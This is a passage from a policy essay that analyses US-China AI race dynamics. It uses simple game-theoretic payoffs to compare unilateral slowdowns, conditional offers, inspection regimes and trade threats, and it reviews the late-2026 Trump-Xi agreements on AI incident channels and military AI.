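Sometimes no step is both informative and safe. In one version of the earlier example, a state with a nine-month lead could bear to lose six months of it. A greedy state could expect to gain seven months by passing as benign, so any halt long enough to persuade the rival would be too dangerous. The state can still slow down by itself for other reasons. It can also offer to slow down if its rival does, or keep racing until both governments have signed an agreement that inspectors can check.

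| Route | What the sender learns about the rival | What the rival learns about the sender | What the sender risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act first | Whether it makes a sacrifice nobody required | Little, since a greedy state might take any step this small | Up to six months of lead |
| Make a conditional offer | Whether it accepts terms that would benefit it | Little, unless the sender expected it to accept | Almost nothing until the rival accepts |
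| Wait for a verified agreement | How much inspection it will tolerate | Little from a signature, more from the access the sender allows | The dangers of the race until then, and undetected cheating afterwards |

### The case for acting first

A government that fears accidents can benefit from a slowdown even if the slowdown persuades nobody, including Beijing. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that limits on American developers would be valuable despite the threat from China, and should become international as early as feasible. The example state could give up as much as six months of its lead by slowing down for this reason.

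Some safety measures would need more than that. The group discusses companies agreeing to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. That would set progress back by about 15 months, as a tenfold cut in compute would, so the example state could not switch completely unless its rival did too.

Washington could also try to calm Beijing without giving up any lead in AI. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* recommends assuring Chinese leaders that the United States does not mean to destabilize their authority, which could give them more room to take precautions of their own. Washington would sacrifice little by giving this assurance, but it could do so even if it were insincere, so the assurance would be weak evidence of its intentions.

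The sender learns most about its rival if the rival responds with a sacrifice that nobody demanded. Silence is harder to interpret, because a benign rival that distrusts the sender would keep racing too. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) uses game theory to explain why a unilateral slowdown doesn't work. That objection is strong if the sender slows down only to change the rival's behavior, but much weaker if the sender wanted a slower pace anyway.

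### The case for waiting

On December 6, 2026, Amodei wrote that the American AI industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Anthropic had announced its own slowdown steps the week before, so he evidently sees a large difference between one company's restraint and a national pause.

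Republican leaders have opposed a moratorium outright. House Speaker Mike Johnson said, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). President Trump accepted the need for some regulation, but he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and suggested that winning the race would help address the risks (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Later that month he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026) contrasted this position even with Xi Jinping's in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*.

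The officials' position is strongest if falling behind would be irreversible and nobody can check what the rival is doing. The government then has no safe way to test its rival's intentions, and every month of lead it keeps is a month it could later spend on safety. But racing is also dangerous, and a greedy government would cite the same reasons to Beijing for refusing to slow down.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing is self-defeating. If superintelligence could overpower a nuclear-armed rival, losing control of it would be just as dangerous to the state that built it. Even a system that stayed under control would give whoever ran it enormous power at home, which they think would probably end liberal democracy in the United States. They therefore think rivals face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each side prefers to hold back as long as the other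 does.

The earlier payoffs show how fear of an accident could produce this result. A greedy state earns 2 points by racing alone and 1 from mutual restraint. If losing control of its own system would give it a payoff of −9, it prefers mutual restraint when it thinks the chance of losing control is above 9 percent. But if its leaders valued dominance at 50 points, they would race unless they thought that chance was above 83 percent. Whether the states face a trust dilemma depends on how dangerous leaders believe racing is and how badly they want to dominate, and both can change.

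Advocates of an enforced treaty want to write this shared interest into rules. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the size of training runs, prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence, and track AI chips to verify compliance. Scher and colleagues thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but conceded that the political will did not exist and that better AI methods could weaken the agreement.

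That concession is a serious problem for anyone who plans to wait, because with each year of delay inspectors would have to find much smaller sites.

### How far inspections can replace trust

The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says that slowing AI requires mutual self-interest rather than trust. A May 2026 op-ed in Townhall, a conservative news site, argues that a shared threat can sustain cooperation between governments that distrust each other. But each government still has to judge how likely the other is to cheat and how likely inspectors are to notice.

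The table shows how much trust a benign state needs under the harsher payoffs, in which a state that holds back alone loses nine points. It assumes that greedy states always cheat, that inspectors are equally likely to catch either side, and that catching a cheat in time returns both sides to the race, where each gets zero points.

| Chance that inspectors catch a cheat in time | Trust a benign state needs before it holds back |
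|---|---|
| 0 percent | 90 percent |
| 50 percent | 75 percent |
| 90 percent | 32 percent |
| 99 percent | 4 percent |

Excellent inspections could make an agreement workable between governments that think very badly of each other. Mediocre ones barely help.

Inspections can also deter cheating. A greedy state gets 1 point for complying and 2 for cheating successfully, so it complies if inspectors are more than 50 percent likely to catch it. If successful cheating were worth 50 points, the chance of catching it would have to exceed 98 percent. Adding a 10-point penalty for getting caught would lower that threshold to about 82 percent, which is a good argument for backing inspections with penalties.

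Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Developments since they wrote in 2024 make this doubtful. The leading models are commercial products, and inspectors would struggle to tell some kinds of training from ordinary customer use.

One government also has to let the inspectors in first, which may reveal where its data centers are, how it trains its models and which of its systems are vulnerable. This exposure may still be useful to a planner with no other good step, because inspection can distinguish a benign state from a greedy one even when no halt could do so safely. Suppose that by admitting inspectors, a benign state would lose one month of its lead through leaked methods, but a greedy state would lose eight months because it would have to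 abandon a secret project. If the greedy state expected to gain only seven months from passing as benign, it would refuse, while the benign state would lose little by accepting.

Inviting inspectors is an informative signal only if they can choose where to look. Otherwise, a greedy state could show them its declared sites, keep its secret project elsewhere, and lose no more than a benign state would. An invitation to visit a single data center is a reasonable start, but the rival should give it little weight until inspectors can also visit other sites they suspect.

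Intentions matter again if the agreement ends. If the chance that one side withdraws is 10 percent each year, the chance that the agreement collapses within five years is 41 percent. The United States would probably still have far more chips than China, and China would need to know how a future U.S. president might use them. Dismantling data centers would ease China's concern, because it would see any rebuilding begin and have time to respond.

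### Whether a conditional offer is a signal

A conditional offer seems to combine the advantages of acting and waiting, because the sender gives up nothing unless its rival does too. A greedy state might make one for the same reason. If it expects a refusal, it can make a generous offer, blame its rival for the continuing race and carry on as before.

Suppose a greedy state expects to win the race and is deciding whether to offer its rival a deal. If the rival accepted, the greedy state would have to honor the deal and would lose the equivalent of five months of lead. If the rival refused, the greedy state would gain the equivalent of one month from looking reasonable. It therefore does better by making the offer whenever it thinks the chance of acceptance is below one in six. Such an offer is close to cheap talk if the sender thinks the rival will almost certainly refuse.

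The weakness of Amodei's condition is that a greedy American government could propose a global pause at little risk if it thought China was very unlikely to agree. This doesn't show that Amodei is insincere, and he cannot commit the United States anyway. But Beijing would learn much more from an offer that Washington expected it to accept.

A sender can make its offer more informative by proposing terms that the rival has good reason to accept, which makes bluffing riskier, and by making it hard to back out. For example, Congress could pass a law requiring American developers to stop large training runs once China stops its own and admits inspectors. Without inspections, even an accepted offer is weak evidence of a state's intentions, because a greedy state could agree and then cheat.

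A greedy state that doubts it can win the race has less reason to bluff. Under the earlier payoffs, it prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, so it would sign a treaty it could not cheat on. The rival would learn little from the signature about whether the state was greedy, but that might not matter if the inspections were good enough.

The sender can learn about its rival from the reply. Suppose the sender thinks its rival is equally likely to be benign or greedy, and that 60 percent of benign states would accept the terms but only 20 percent of greedy ones would. Acceptance should raise its estimate that the rival is benign to 75 percent, and refusal should lower it to 33 percent. If the terms are so bad that almost any state would refuse them, the sender learns almost nothing from a refusal.

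### Terms China could accept

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that Beijing will not agree to slow down on terms that leave it permanently in second place. In an earlier essay, they explained that second place is so frightening because the loser could face annihilation in a war if the winner gained unassailable military dominance.

How a deal limits development determines whether it would make second place permanent. Under a proportional limit that held both countries to half their usual pace, China would need 18 months to close a nine-month gap. If both accepted a fixed ceiling at the current American level, China could catch up in nine months. An American government might want proportional limits because they would prolong its lead, and China would reject them for the same reason.

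This is a problem for the example state, which wants to keep at least three months of lead, mainly as insurance against cheating. Better inspections could replace some of that lead. If inspectors would catch a violation within weeks, the state might accept equality under a ceiling. If catching one might take half a year, the state would be right to refuse. Goldstein and Salib had earlier suggested a more ambitious solution, in which the two countries jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. Neither country would then be second, but each would have to trust the other with the world's most powerful AI system.

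Goldstein and Salib also want the United States to be ready to threaten severe limits on trade if China will not make a deal. At its best, this proposal addresses the main weakness of a conditional offer, that the rival can refuse and lose nothing, because China would lose trade by refusing. It also gives Washington something to offer, since it can promise to keep commerce flowing for as long as China complies.

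However, China could retaliate. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that China controls roughly 70 percent of the world's supply of rare earth minerals and has already restricted their export. Supply chains also rerouted around American tariffs. Threats over chips may have lost some force too, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy.

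Beijing would also have to believe that Washington would carry out the threat after a refusal and drop it after an agreement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes the United States as torn between using its technology controls as bargaining chips and enforcing them strictly, and predicts a policy between the two. That would leave Beijing unsure about both the threat and the promise to drop it.

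In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) opposes Goldstein and Salib and wants to keep safety talks separate from economic disputes. She points out that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had already warned that such talks could be another attempt to contain China. A trade threat would seem to confirm that fear.

Pressure also makes acceptance less informative. Suppose a threat raises the share of benign states that would accept from 60 to 90 percent, and the share of greedy states from 20 to 70 percent. If the sender initially sees a 50 percent chance that the other state is benign, acceptance would raise that estimate to only 56 percent, compared with 75 percent without the threat. Threats therefore make most sense for a treaty with strong inspections, where behavior matters more than character, and are a poor way to begin a relationship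 that depends on trust.

### What the two governments agreed in late 2026

The United States and China had held no official talks on AI safety for two years when they decided to resume them. Just before Xi's September visit to Washington, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping slowdown was unlikely but narrower cooperation was possible.

Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models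 before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quoted Xi's call to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, but mentioned no agreement on military decisions. The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

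None of these commitments requires either country to build AI more slowly. A greedy government would want an incident channel too, since it could be hurt by a misunderstanding or by someone else's runaway system. The promise about military decisions would be informative only if keeping it meant giving up a real advantage, and neither side announced a way to check it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls, including those on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

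Still, the contacts are useful for a later agreement. A channel for reporting accidents could also carry questions about a suspicious data center, and officials who compare testing methods may come to agree about the danger. The leaders expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Amodei thinks a global slowdown is more realistic without a treaty, if democracies adopt security and export controls that constrain China, and China limits its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party. Neither side would need to trust the other. But the slowdown could end as soon as Chinese leaders felt able to control their own systems, and the export controls would give them a reason to go faster.

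### Choosing a route

A planner who has found no step that is both informative and safe could proceed as follows.

1. **Act first if a slower pace is worth its cost for safety alone.** Stay within the loss the state can bear, and set an end date. The planner should not count on persuading the rival.
2. **Invite inspectors before offering a longer halt, if a benign state would lose little by it.** Start with one site and widen the access if the rival reciprocates. This is the most promising unilateral step when a greedy state would have much more to hide.
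3. **Make a conditional offer when the rival has a realistic chance of accepting.** The terms should give it a way out of second place, and the sender should be ready to carry them out the next day. If refusal is almost certain, the offer may still help to start a negotiation, but neither side should treat it as evidence of good intent.
4. **Insist on a verified agreement before risking more than the state can safely lose.** With a nine-month lead and a minimum of three, the example state could accept a joint halt only if it could detect cheating and return to full speed within six months. It would need faster detection if the terms allowed its rival to catch up.
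5. **Use threats only to obtain an agreement that inspectors can enforce.** Before making one, the planner should estimate the likely retaliation and decide exactly what the rival must do to have the pressure lifted.
6. **If inspectors could not catch cheating in time, look for a narrower limit that each side can check.** The 1963 test ban left out underground tests for this reason. Meanwhile, the state should keep the incident channel open and avoid promises that it could not safely honor.
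7. **Prepare the full agreement even if nobody will sign it yet.** Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged global cooperation unlikely before a major incident. After such an incident, governments may have only weeks in which they are willing to act, so negotiators should already have a draft text and tested inspection methods.
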